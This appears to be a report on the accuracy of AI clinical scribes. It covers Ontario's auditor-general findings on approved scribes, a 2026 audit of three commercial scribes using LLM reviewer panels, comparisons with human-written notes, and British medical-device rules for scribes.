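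*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) argues that clinicians who trust an automated draft are less likely to notice missing information than a visible mistake. Omissions are also common. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found them in 15.4% of the notes they audited from three commercial scribes.

There is little evidence for this argument, though it is plausible. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compares its own results with published tests of human reviewers and tentatively concludes that people miss omissions, but no more often than they miss other errors. If so, clinicians may be unreliable at finding errors of every kind.

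Software that checks notes is particularly weak at detecting omissions. The same paper describes tests in which a language model scored pairs of notes, one accurate and one with a planted error. One model gave the flawed note the worse score 89% of the time when the error was something written in the note, but only 56% of the time when it was an omission, even with an explicit instruction to look for omissions. Guessing would give 50%.

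The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The best version flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the accurate ones. It would therefore miss nearly two-thirds of notes like the one without the migraine instruction. Nabla's check starts from the facts in the note instead, so it could catch an invented Prozac instruction but would not look for a missing one.

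Careful review also takes time, which is what scribes are supposed to save. Ziser Dawood found that reviewing and editing a draft often took almost as long as writing a note from scratch. One large study cited in the same article found a saving of about 0.7 minutes per note. Yet Ziser Dawood had heard talk of using the saved time to see two extra patients a day. If managers fill that time before anyone has measured how long a proper review takes, clinicians will probably read their drafts less carefully and miss more errors.

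### The number of patients harmed

The evidence so far includes individual cases, error counts and doctors' opinions, but no estimate of how many patients AI scribes have harmed. Such an estimate would need every part of the chain from the draft to the patient:

$$\text{patients harmed} \approx N \times p_{\text{error}} \times p_{\text{missed}} \times p_{\text{acted on}} \times p_{\text{harm}}$$

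N is the number of notes. The four probabilities are that a draft contains a serious error, that the clinician misses it, that somebody acts on it, and that the action injures the patient. Each probability after the first applies only to errors that got through the step before.

Researchers know most about the first probability, though *From authoring to editing* points out that error rates come largely from validation studies rather than everyday use. It also says that published evidence does not establish whether clinicians can review AI notes competently, or whether they actually do. Comparing AI drafts with the notes clinicians signed would help, but *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found only limited work of this kind.

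The last two probabilities are harder to measure, so researchers often rely on doctors' judgement. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024. They evaluated 356 of the notes and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it. These ratings can help a clinic decide which errors to fix first, but they don't show whether any patient was harmed.

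Serious harm could affect many people and still be so rare that an individual clinician never sees it. To use invented figures, if one signed note in a hundred contained a serious error and one in a thousand of those errors injured somebody, a health service producing ten million notes a year would injure 100 patients each year. A doctor writing 5,000 notes a year would expect to injure one patient in twenty years.

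Those 100 cases would also be hard to connect. According to The Next Web, the NHS in England uses 27 scribes without national oversight, and the MHRA has not classified them as medical devices. A practice that has deleted its recordings may mistake a scribe's error for a typo.

A better estimate would require researchers to follow errors in signed notes through later letters, prescriptions and appointments. Zhou and colleagues did this on a very small scale, searching the later records of the patients whose signed notes lacked a clinically significant word. They found no evidence that the omissions had persisted.

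## How Ontario approved twenty AI scribes that had made errors in its own tests

The Ontario government tested AI scribes on two simulated consultations to draw up a list of approved products for clinics. The list took effect in April 2025, and all 20 products on it had made errors in the tests.

The details come from *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, which Ontario's auditor general, Shelley Spence, published on 12 May 2026. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, ran the procurement. It consulted the health ministry, the agency Ontario Health, and OntarioMD, which advises doctors on digital tools and is a subsidiary of the province's medical association.

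Clinics may buy scribes that are not on the list, so approval works as a recommendation. Supply Ontario's *Enhancing Patient Care* (2025) told clinicians that approved products "meet provincial requirements for clinical functions, data security and privacy". In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI scribe VOR program created for Ontario doctors* (2025), OntarioMD's chief medical officer, Chandi Chandrasena, said that family doctors had helped develop every criterion, including the one for accuracy. A doctor could reasonably have assumed that an approved scribe had done well on accuracy.

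### A pass mark of 371

The procurement had two stages. In the first, vendors declared that their products met certain requirements, such as having security controls and generating comprehensive notes. Those that did went on to the second, where evaluators scored them out of 530. A score of 371 (70%) was enough for approval.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
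| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 83 |
| Security | 93 | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 43 |
| Business, such as training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| **Total** | **530** | **405** |

Presence in Ontario, which included ownership, local partnerships and the location of the company's headquarters, was worth 30% of the points. Accuracy was worth 4% and bias controls 2%. A vendor could earn more points by accepting Supply Ontario's contract without changes than by having a scribe that wrote perfect notes.

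No criterion in the second stage had a minimum score. A product with no points at all for accuracy could therefore still reach

$$530 - 20 = 510$$

which is 139 points above the pass mark. A vendor with zero for accuracy, bias controls and security could still score 407 and pass. But a vendor with no points for presence in Ontario needed full marks on everything else, because 530 − 159 is exactly 371.

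This matters even if no approved vendor scored zero on accuracy. If the average approved vendor had lost all 12 of its accuracy points, its total would have fallen from 405 to 393, and it would still have passed comfortably.

A government may have good reasons to favour local companies, though Supply Ontario already gave separate points for keeping patient data in Canada. Heidi, which is originally Australian, missed the first list. It protested in an open letter that Canadian clinicians were already using its scribe in over 1.5 million consultations a month. Heidi did not give its score, so it is unclear whether the points for presence in Ontario kept it off the list.

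### The two simulated consultations

Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated conversations between a health professional and a patient. The vendors ran the recordings through their products and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether each note was accurate and complete.

| Error | Approved products (out of 20) |
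|---|---|
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Invented content | 9 |
| Missed key mental health details in at least one test | 17 |
| Missed them in both tests | 6 |

The invented content included referrals for therapy and blood tests. Some notes recorded that the patient had anxiety, which the speakers had not discussed. Another invented finding was "no masses found", which is particularly risky because another doctor might think somebody had already checked the patient for lumps and decide not to check again.

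Omissions were the most common kind of error if we count every product that missed mental health details in at least one of the two tests. They look like the rarest in the auditor general's summary chart because it includes only the six products that missed those details in both tests. All 20 vendors had reached this stage by declaring, among other things, that their products wrote comprehensive notes.

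Nobody watched the scribes generate the notes. Vendors signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. A scribe that omits something important from half its notes would have a 97% chance of producing at least one complete note in five attempts. Most vendors probably did not select their notes very carefully, since so many of the submitted notes contained errors, but any selection would have made the products look better than they were.

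Supply Ontario also accepted vendors' descriptions of how they controlled bias, without requiring test results. Its public page for the list, *Tender-20123*, says approved scribes must be able to handle diverse accents. Recognisers often make more errors with some accents than with others, so a vendor's description of its procedures is much weaker evidence than a test.

OntarioMD advised doctors to review the notes, but the products did not have to make them confirm that they had done so. The auditor general cited British rules, which have since changed, as a stricter model. Requiring confirmation would at least remind busy doctors to check the draft, but it would not guarantee a careful check. In the American dictation study, doctors signed notes that still contained blanks left by the transcriptionists.

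### How much two recordings can show

The tests show that these errors were common across the market. Twelve vendors got a drug wrong even though they had the recordings and knew the government was evaluating them.

But 60% is the share of products that made a drug error, not the share of prescriptions that scribes get wrong. The test used only two conversations, so one unusual or badly pronounced drug name could have caused errors in most of the products. Some products may also use the same recogniser or language model, in which case their errors would not be independent.

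Two notes are far too few to measure a product's error rate. A scribe that made serious errors in 30% of consultations would have a 49% chance of making none in two consultations (0.7 × 0.7). To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, evaluators would need about 300 consultations in a row with no serious errors.

The results also don't help much in choosing between the products. Eleven products missed mental health details in one of the two tests and six missed them in both, so 23 of the 40 notes (57.5%) lacked some of these details. If all 20 products were equally good, each with a 57.5% chance of missing something in each note, then on average between six and seven would fail both tests and between three and four would pass both. The actual numbers were six and three, so the three that passed both may just have been lucky.

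Rejecting every product with a drug error would therefore have been a crude way to pick the best ones, although it would have cut the list to eight. Supply Ontario could have asked vendors to fix the errors and then tested the scribes on many new recordings, with evaluators watching. The new recordings would matter because a vendor could easily fix one drug name without making its scribe better at recognising others.

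### Test errors and clinical review

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, said the errors had arisen only while the province was reviewing products, "not actually in operational use with doctors" (CHCH, *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*). Spence answered that the software was in use and that her own doctor had used a scribe at a recent appointment.

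Crawford is right that the tests do not show how many errors reached patients' records. But they were meant to predict how the products would perform in clinics, and the province approved the products without testing them again. According to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*, more than 5,000 physicians were taking part in the programme and no cases of harm had been reported. This is only mildly reassuring, because people can't report errors they haven't noticed.

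Crawford also argued that humans remain in charge, saying that doctors make any final decisions about prescribing (CP24, *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing*, 2026). This protects a patient when the doctor who wrote the prescription also checks the note. It offers less protection months later, when another doctor relies on the note to find out what the patient is taking.

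Several physicians interviewed for *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) made a similar objection. They said the audit had not taken into account that doctors are expected to review the notes. Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, compared a scribe's draft to notes written by a medical student. The objection is partly fair, since the tests measured drafts, not signed notes. But the auditor general did discuss review, and she proposed compulsory confirmation to make it more dependable.

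The doctors' habits suggest that they take the risk of drug errors seriously. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton who helped develop a scribe, often repeats key details back to patients so that the software has a second chance to capture them. Ogunyemi had heard of colleagues who spell out drug names, or say both the brand and generic names. Another doctor, Nihal Haque, had to correct a note that recorded a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week as a non-drinker.

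Li also said that the tests dated from 2024 and that models had improved greatly since. Will Falk, a health consultant, made the same point in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), but thought scribes "probably still do" hallucinate. The auditor general gives no date for the tests. Slides from OntarioMD's *Sustainable implementation of AI* (2025) show that the procurement was still under way that January, so the tested products were probably well over a year old when the audit came out.

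This is a good reason not to use the results as current error rates, but it does not excuse the scoring, which would have let through an inaccurate product in any year. Neither Li nor Falk offered new results from the same kind of test to show that the approved products had improved.

Other doctors thought the press had paid too much attention to hallucinations. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn*, Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, family doctors who use scribes themselves, argued that the most important finding was how heavily Supply Ontario had relied on vendors' own claims. For example, 11 of the 20 approved vendors had submitted no independent security report or certificate. Raza and Spithoff added that journalists had since caught one approved vendor using testimonials from doctors who did not exist.

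### Supply Ontario's response and the longer list

Supply Ontario accepted most of the recommendations on scribes, though several of its commitments were tentative:

| Recommendation | Supply Ontario's response |
|---|---|
| Give accuracy, bias, security and privacy more weight | Disagreed |
| Set minimum scores for them | Agreed, for future AI procurements |
| Make users confirm that they have reviewed each note | Agreed to study with vendors whether this is feasible in future procurements |
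| Require bias test results or run its own bias tests | Agreed to require vendors' results in future |
| Require live demonstrations | Agreed to "consider" them in future |
| Obtain independent security reports every year | Agreed, and said current contracts already require them |

Supply Ontario defended the weights by arguing that the scores, combined with the mandatory requirements of the first stage, gave enough importance to accuracy, bias, security and privacy. But the first stage relied on declarations, and the tests had shown that the declaration about comprehensive notes was unreliable.

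Minimum scores could still fix much of the problem. When a product needs only 70% of the points to pass, it can score zero on any criterion worth less than 30%. Even if Supply Ontario had tripled the points for accuracy, a product that earned none of them could have passed. A minimum score for accuracy would have excluded that product, however many points accuracy was worth. But Supply Ontario replied that the new minimums will emphasise security and privacy, and did not specifically mention accuracy.

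Live demonstrations are practical. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) reports that Canada Health Infoway used them when it tested vendors. Infoway ran a national programme, which drew on Ontario's earlier work, to give up to 10,000 clinicians a free scribe for a year.

In January 2026, after the auditors had finished their fieldwork but before they published their findings, Supply Ontario (2026) invited new companies to apply to join its list of AI scribe vendors. Companies already on the list could not take part, so this round did not retest them. A later version of the list has 29 vendors, including Heidi and all 18 companies named on the earlier version.

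People still disagree about whether to use scribes at all. In *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care*, Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026) urged patients to refuse them. Refusing may not be easy. A participant at the C.D. Howe Institute's meeting described a physician who had declined to see a patient who did not want a scribe.

The auditor general's office will check on the recommendations after two years and again after five. The first check is due in about May 2028. The current arrangement with the vendors expires a month earlier, unless Supply Ontario uses its option to extend the arrangement by a year.

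## One note in three: an audit of three AI scribes in 2026

In August 2026 Fox and colleagues published a much larger audit than Ontario's. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified error in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%). When they reviewed a sample of the notes again with a more lenient instruction, the share with at least one error rose from 28% to 97%.

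The team works at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI. The company could benefit if buyers decide that scribes need more evaluation, though the team did not audit a Composo product. The team published its prompts and all its findings, with evidence from the transcripts, so others can check the count. It did not name the three scribes, and it withheld their notes because the products' terms restrict republication.

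### From 13,678 suspected errors to 618

No real patients took part. In 57 of the consultations, British clinicians talked to actors playing patients. Another 45 were simulated American outpatient visits. The team wrote the other 40 and, in 30 of them, planted details that scribes tend to get wrong. Scribes B and C worked from recordings. Scribe A worked from written transcripts and produced two versions of each note, so it supplied half of all the notes. None of the scribes had access to a patient record.

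AI models then did nearly all the checking:

1. Claude Opus 5 compared every note with its transcript twelve times. Eleven of the searches each looked for one kind of mistake, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth looked for anything else. Together they produced 13,678 suspected errors.
2. The team dropped those that the model had rated unimportant, which left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 separately reviewed each of these, with instructions to refute it if they reasonably could. Both rejected 4,663 and both kept 423.
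4. GPT-5.4 decided the 812 cases on which they disagreed, and kept 195.

That left 423 + 195 = 618 verified findings. More than one search could find the same mistake, so the team estimated that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. The duplicates do not affect the headline rate, because a note counts once no matter how many findings it has.

The overall rate of 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) applies only to this mix of consultations, because the rate was 43% for the British recordings, 28% for the American ones and 17% for the team's own scenarios. The traps planted in those scenarios therefore did not inflate the overall rate.

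### What the scribes got wrong

The team sorted most of the findings into 17 groups. These are the five largest, plus a small one that did not fit any published category of scribe error:

| Kind of error | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medicines | 111 | 47 | 33 |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 |
| Doctor's stated diagnosis missing | 53 | 32 | 22 |
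| "Yesterday" and similar words turned into a calendar date | 44 | 20 | 17 |
| Physical examination recorded for a remote consultation | 42 | 13 | 10 |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 2 | 1 |

Some medication errors changed the dose or the drug. One doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the dose in the note was 500 mg up to four times a day, half as much. In another note, the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps appeared as nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned.

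The allergy errors could be more dangerous. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin for suspected heart attacks, so a doctor who believed the note might withhold it.

Scribes B and C both recorded physical examinations for telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but could not. Scribe C's note still had a physical examination section that described the patient's rash. A later reader would assume a clinician had seen the rash.

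The retracted treatment was a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still. The clinician proposed one, immediately took it back and said they would brace the arm instead. Scribe A wrote "Thumb spica applied", and Scribe B made the same mistake. A checker that only searched the transcript for "thumb spica" would find the phrase and might pass the note. All 11 findings came from this one conversation, so they don't show how often scribes miss a change of mind.

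In 11 consultations, scribes also recorded plans as completed actions. In one, the patient still had to arrange an ECG (a heart tracing) with reception, but the scribe recorded that the clinic had already done it. The next doctor might not notice that the patient never had the test.

The invented identities are partly a product of the test. When the audio did not give a patient's name or sex, the scribes often made one up, and one note called a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. In a clinic, the scribe could often take these details from the patient's record. It would also have the date of the visit, so it could reasonably turn "yesterday" into a date. Without the identity and date errors, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The rate in clinics may differ, because a patient record might prevent other errors too, or introduce new ones if it is out of date.

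An AI grader rated 476 of the 617 graded findings as critical, meaning they could plausibly change treatment or affect safety. Earlier steps had already removed most of the minor errors, so this proportion of about three-quarters does not apply to all scribe errors.

### Hearing errors and summarising errors

Fox and colleagues did not record whether each error came from mishearing or from bad summarising, but their design gives some clues.

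Scribe A worked from transcripts, so it could not introduce speech recognition errors, yet 21.3% of its notes contained a verified error, and all 53 findings in the missing-diagnosis group came from it. Scribes B and C, which worked from audio, had rates about twice as high, at 40.4% and 42.3%. Speech recognition errors may explain part of the gap, but the products also differ in other ways, such as the format of their notes. Many of the errors that B and C made clearly had other causes, such as a physical examination recorded for a phone call.

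Other errors do look like mishearing. Scribe C turned Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, into cetirizine, an antihistamine. Another error probably involved both mishearing and poor summarising. A patient reported a temperature of 37°C taken at home, and Scribe C listed 13.7°C among the measurements from the visit. The recogniser may have produced the wrong number, but presenting a home reading as one taken at the visit is a summarising error.

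Software can also transcribe every word correctly and attribute some of them to the wrong person. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians described a draft that recorded a spouse's transplant history as the patient's. Another included a discussion about a different patient's chemotherapy, because a nurse had come into the room to talk about it.

Checking the transcript before the software summarises it would separate these causes. Nolan and Burke (2026) did this in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, counting wrong, missing and added words separately from speech credited to the wrong person. An audit could do the same for each product if the vendor lets auditors see the transcript.

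### What two clinicians thought of the findings

Two clinicians checked small samples of the AI panel's decisions without seeing whether the panel had kept or rejected each item.

| Clinician | Verified findings accepted as real errors | Rejected findings accepted as real errors |
|---|---|---|
| The study's physician author, who designed the method | 20 of 21 | 9 of 9 |
| Hannah Warren-Miell, who had no other role in the study | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 |

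The first column suggests that most of the verified findings are real. But the clinicians checked only 33 of the 618, and with samples this small, nearly a quarter of the findings could still be false.

The second column suggests that the panel was too strict. The clinicians thought all 13 of these rejected findings, which the panel had rated as important, were real errors. The 31.3% figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

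However, the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items, so they may simply have tended to agree with whatever they were shown. The team could have tested this by adding some deliberately false claims of error, but did not.

### The same suspected errors under a different instruction

To measure how much the panel's strictness mattered, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes, with 1,295 suspected errors, again. They changed only the instruction.

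Under the original instruction, the model had to be a "hard skeptic" and reject any suspected error it was unsure about. It also had to excuse paraphrases, justified clinical inferences and anything that didn't matter clinically. Under the new instruction, it had to decide whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before it entered the record, even if the problem was minor or arguable.

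| Reviewer | Instruction | Suspected errors kept | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |
| Full panel | Strict | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

Under the new instruction, the lenient review kept all 134 errors that the full panel had kept and added another 889, many of them arguable or minor. For example, the panel kept 4.3% of the complaints about text in the wrong section of a note, while the lenient review kept 88.5%. A model searching for a reason to excuse misplaced text can usually find one, even though a reviewer would usually want the text moved.

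Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. If the team had used GPT-5.5 alone, it might have reported errors in more than half of all notes instead of one in three.

None of these percentages is the true error rate, because each measures something different. The one from the strict instructions is roughly the share of notes with an error that is hard to defend, and the one from the lenient instructions is the share that a careful editor would change. A hospital worried about patient safety might also want to know how many notes have an error that could change someone's treatment.

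Fox and colleagues also describe similar results from two scribe companies. One company's researchers stopped counting reasonable clinical inferences as errors, and the share of notes with errors fell from 35.2% to 9.1%. The other company found errors in 24.4% of its notes using an automated reviewer, but in only 6.2% when clinicians checked the same notes unaided.

Strictness also affects which kinds of error appear in the results. The panel kept 24.6% of the suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. Checking whether the transcript supports a statement takes less judgement than deciding whether a missing fact belonged in the note. The panel also didn't count a fact that appeared anywhere in the note as omitted, even if a doctor would have looked for it in another section. As a result, omissions made up only 23.1% of the verified findings.

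### Why the published rates are so far apart

According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Much of the disagreement between audits comes from differences in what they count and who counts it.

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial scribes with scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits. Medical residents read the doctor's lines aloud and researchers read the patient's. The residents then checked the draft notes and found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 notes (70%). Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. The residents had just taken part in the whole conversation, so they were probably better at noticing missing details than a doctor checking notes at the end of the day.

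The lowest rate in that range comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). Most of the team worked at Tortus AI, a London company that makes an AI scribe. Fifty doctors checked 450 AI-written notes sentence by sentence. They found that 1.47% of the sentences in the notes contained hallucinations, and that 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts contained relevant information the notes left out. The software worked from finished transcripts, so these figures don't include speech recognition errors.

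The percentages sound tiny, but a note has about 29 sentences and a transcript about 110. Per note, they amount to:

$$\frac{191 \text{ hallucinated} + 1{,}712 \text{ omitted sentences}}{450 \text{ notes}} \approx 4.2$$

The audit found 4.2 errors per note, most of them minor. The doctors judged that about 0.8 per note could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Biro and colleagues found fewer errors, 2.9 per note.

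The 1.47% figure is also an average across 18 versions of the software, including some failed experiments. One version made the model list the facts in a transcript before writing the note. It produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, and the researchers considered it too inaccurate to be useful. A better version made one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes.

Two other studies compared scribes with people. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) reported hallucinations in 31% of notes from the scribe company Suki. Reddy and colleagues (2026) at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American veterans, scored the quality of notes from 11 scribes instead of counting errors.

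| Study | What the result measures | Who judged the notes | What the software received | Result for AI notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Notes with any verified error | AI models told to refute errors | Audio or transcript | 31.3% |
| Biro and colleagues | Notes with any error | Residents who had read the script aloud | Live speech | 70% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Hallucinated note sentences; omitted transcript sentences | Doctors, in pairs | Transcript | 1.47%; 3.45% |
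| Palm and colleagues | Notes with a hallucination | Clinicians answering yes or no | Audio | 31% |
| Reddy and colleagues | Quality score out of 50 | Blinded raters | Audio | 20.3 in the worst case |

Even the two results of 31% are not comparable, because Fox and colleagues counted every kind of error, including omissions, while Palm and colleagues counted only hallucinations.

Two of the figures use the same unit, the share of notes with omissions. Fox and colleagues found 15.4%, and physicians who evaluated their own AI-drafted notes in a 2024 pilot reported 18%. The similarity may still be a coincidence, because a strict AI panel and a doctor reviewing their own note could easily miss different omissions.

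A buyer therefore can't rank scribes by comparing error rates from different studies. The buyer would have to test them on the same recordings, with the same reviewers and instructions, and with enough notes to tell them apart. Fox and colleagues warn that a sample the size of theirs, 115 notes, would not reliably distinguish two products whose error rates differ by ten percentage points.

### Comparing scribes with people

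People also make mistakes in notes, so an AI scribe's error rate alone is weak evidence of whether it makes records better or worse. Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes for comparison.

Palm and colleagues took 97 recordings of real outpatient visits and asked specialists who had not been at the visits to write a note from each recording and its transcript. Other clinicians then compared these notes with Suki's without knowing which was which. They reported hallucinations in 20% of the physicians' notes and 31% of Suki's.

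The difference between these rates is more informative than either rate alone, because the same reviewers answered the same question about both sets of notes. The reviewers found "hallucinations" in a fifth of the physicians' notes, which is surprising, and they may have counted reasonable inferences. The comparison is also fairly narrow, since one physician wrote all the human notes in each specialty. Everyone on the research team had ties to Suki. The reviewers preferred Suki's notes to the physicians' by 47% to 39%, and rated them more thorough but wordier.

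Scribes did much worse in the Veterans Health Administration study. According to UW Medicine, 18 clinicians and 11 AI scribes wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits, and the clinicians' notes scored higher for every visit. The gap was widest for a visit about back pain, recorded with background noise. Epocrates reports average scores for that visit of 43.8 for clinicians and 20.3 for scribes. The clinicians could evidently follow the recording, so the scribes' speech recognisers probably struggled with the noise, although a quality score does not identify which stage failed.

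A small hospital trial found the opposite. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and clinicians' notes 34.6, across 18 pairs of notes. The clinicians' notes reflected the clinic's current practice, whereas people in the other two studies wrote notes from recordings for research. Busy clinicians probably write shorter and less organised notes, and the AI notes did best on thoroughness and organisation.

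Reviewers in all three studies rated AI notes lower for accuracy. The difference was small in two of them, at 3.98 against 4.13 out of 5 in Palm and colleagues' study and 4.67 against 4.83 in the hospital trial. In ordinary clinics, a scribe might therefore produce a fuller but slightly less accurate note.

All three studies used versions of PDQI-9, a questionnaire on which reviewers rate qualities such as accuracy and organisation. It measures safety only roughly, since a note could score well overall and still contain a fatal dose. Reviewers may also disagree about the same note. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which the correlation between two reviewers' scores was 0.07, close to no relationship. Suki's researchers now argue that PDQI-9 misses significant errors and omissions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows*.

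Counting errors in human notes would be more useful, but the human and AI counts need to cover the same kinds of error. Asgari and colleagues say that their best versions made fewer major errors than people do. The human figure they cite is at least one error and four omissions per note, and they do not say that it covers only major errors. Their AI notes averaged 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omitted ones when all errors are counted, so the AI and human notes had about the same number of omissions.

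A fairer test would apply the method of Fox and colleagues to AI and human notes from the same consultations, and would include AI drafts that clinicians have corrected. The AI models cost Fox and colleagues only about $530 for 565 notes.

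## Is an AI scribe a medical device? The British decision of 2026

In Britain, a company that sells a medical device must register it with the MHRA and keep watching for problems after clinics start using it. Device law imposes these duties on the seller of an AI scribe only if the scribe counts as a medical device. In April 2025 NHS England advised that scribes which summarise consultations probably do. On 29 July 2026 the MHRA said that a scribe does not count if it only transcribes or summarises what people said, for a clinician to check.

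Whether or not an ordinary scribe counted as a medical device, a company could sell it without any outside body testing its accuracy. Makers of the lowest-risk devices, known as Class I, register them based on their own declaration, and NHS England asked for Class I at a minimum.

### Fifteen months of changing advice

NHS England published its first guidance on scribes on 27 April 2025. In *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, a commentary from the law firm Burges Salmon, Sinclair McAusland took it to mean that a scribe was a device if it produced summaries for a medical purpose. In a later version, NHS England said that software that only transcribes was probably not a device, because a clinician can easily check a transcript. It classed summarising with generative AI as "high functionality", which probably did make the software a device. A summary is harder to check because the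 software has already left things out.

In June 2025 NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, wrote to warn NHS organisations to stop using unregistered scribes, according to Mind the Product's *NHS clamps down on unregistered AI scribing tools* (2025). Most sellers had still not registered their products by the autumn. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* reports a web search in the first half of November 2025 that found 118 scribes on sale. Sellers described nine of them as Class I devices, but the researchers could find only six of those on the MHRA's register.

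NHS England then used its buying advice to put pressure on suppliers. It told them in *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), a procurement notice from October, that they would need Class I status to join a national list. The list opened on 16 January 2026 with 19 suppliers, as NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) announced, and has since grown to 30.

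Suppliers certify themselves. NHS England checks only that each application is complete. It does not endorse any of the products, and it leaves the judgement to local organisations. Ontario's purchasing agency had faults in its scoring, but it did obtain two notes from every product.

Ministers meanwhile wanted the NHS to use scribes more. In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body of clinicians, regulators and technology experts. The UK government's *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI* said that regulatory uncertainty was holding back the use of scribes. The MHRA asked the commission for early advice on scribes and published its own guidance in July 2026. NHS England then revised its guidance to match.

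People disagree about whether this was a change of policy. The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, calls it a departure from the earlier NHS guidance. The law firm Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026) calls it a clarification of how the MHRA applies existing law. The law, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, did not change. But NHS England had written the regulatory section of its earlier guidance with the MHRA, so a company that had registered its summarising scribe on that advice had good reason to be surprised.

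### The intended-purpose test

Under the 2002 regulations, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. The intended purpose is whatever the maker claims in its labels, instructions and promotional materials, including websites and sales presentations.

Software does not become a medical device just because it is used in a clinic. The MHRA gives the example of software that displays a medical textbook. A doctor may use the text to make a diagnosis, but the software only reproduces it. The regulator takes the same view of software that summarises a meeting between clinical experts, even if the summary later helps someone decide on treatment.

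The guidance has nine worked examples, and three of them show how the test applies to scribes.

**Example 2, a plain summariser, is not a medical device.** The scribe listens to a consultation and drafts a summary, which the clinician reviews and corrects before saving. Its maker does not intend it to offer any suggestions or information beyond what the speakers discussed.

If a doctor says "this sounds like angina", a scribe that only summarises can record the suspected angina without being a medical device, but it would be one if its maker designed it to work out the angina from the patient's symptoms. A summarising scribe that adds a diagnosis by mistake stays outside device law, because the MHRA says that unintended outputs, including hallucinations, do not in themselves create a new intended purpose. The false Prozac instruction that a British scribe produced would therefore not have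 made it a medical device.

**Example 7 is the same software with a different advertisement.** The maker claims that the scribe "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". This claim makes it a device, although it makes the same errors as before. This makes some sense, because a doctor who believes the claim may rely more heavily on the summary. But the maker could also escape device law by deleting the claim. The Next Web pointed out that this gives companies a reason to market their scribes as passive transcribers.

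A disclaimer would not have the same effect. Another of the examples is a scribe with an "insights" feature that suggests diagnoses. The MHRA considers it a medical device despite a warning that the feature does not replace traditional methods of diagnosis.

Example 8 is an autonomous agent that saves its transcripts to the patient's record without waiting for a clinician's review, decides which follow-up tests the patient needs, and orders them. It is a medical device because choosing and ordering tests is part of diagnosing and treating a patient.

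The scribe in this example both files unreviewed notes and places orders, but only placing orders is clearly medical. None of the nine examples describes a scribe that files unreviewed notes without placing orders. The status of such a scribe is uncertain because it lacks the review on which Example 2 depends, but filing a note is still paperwork.

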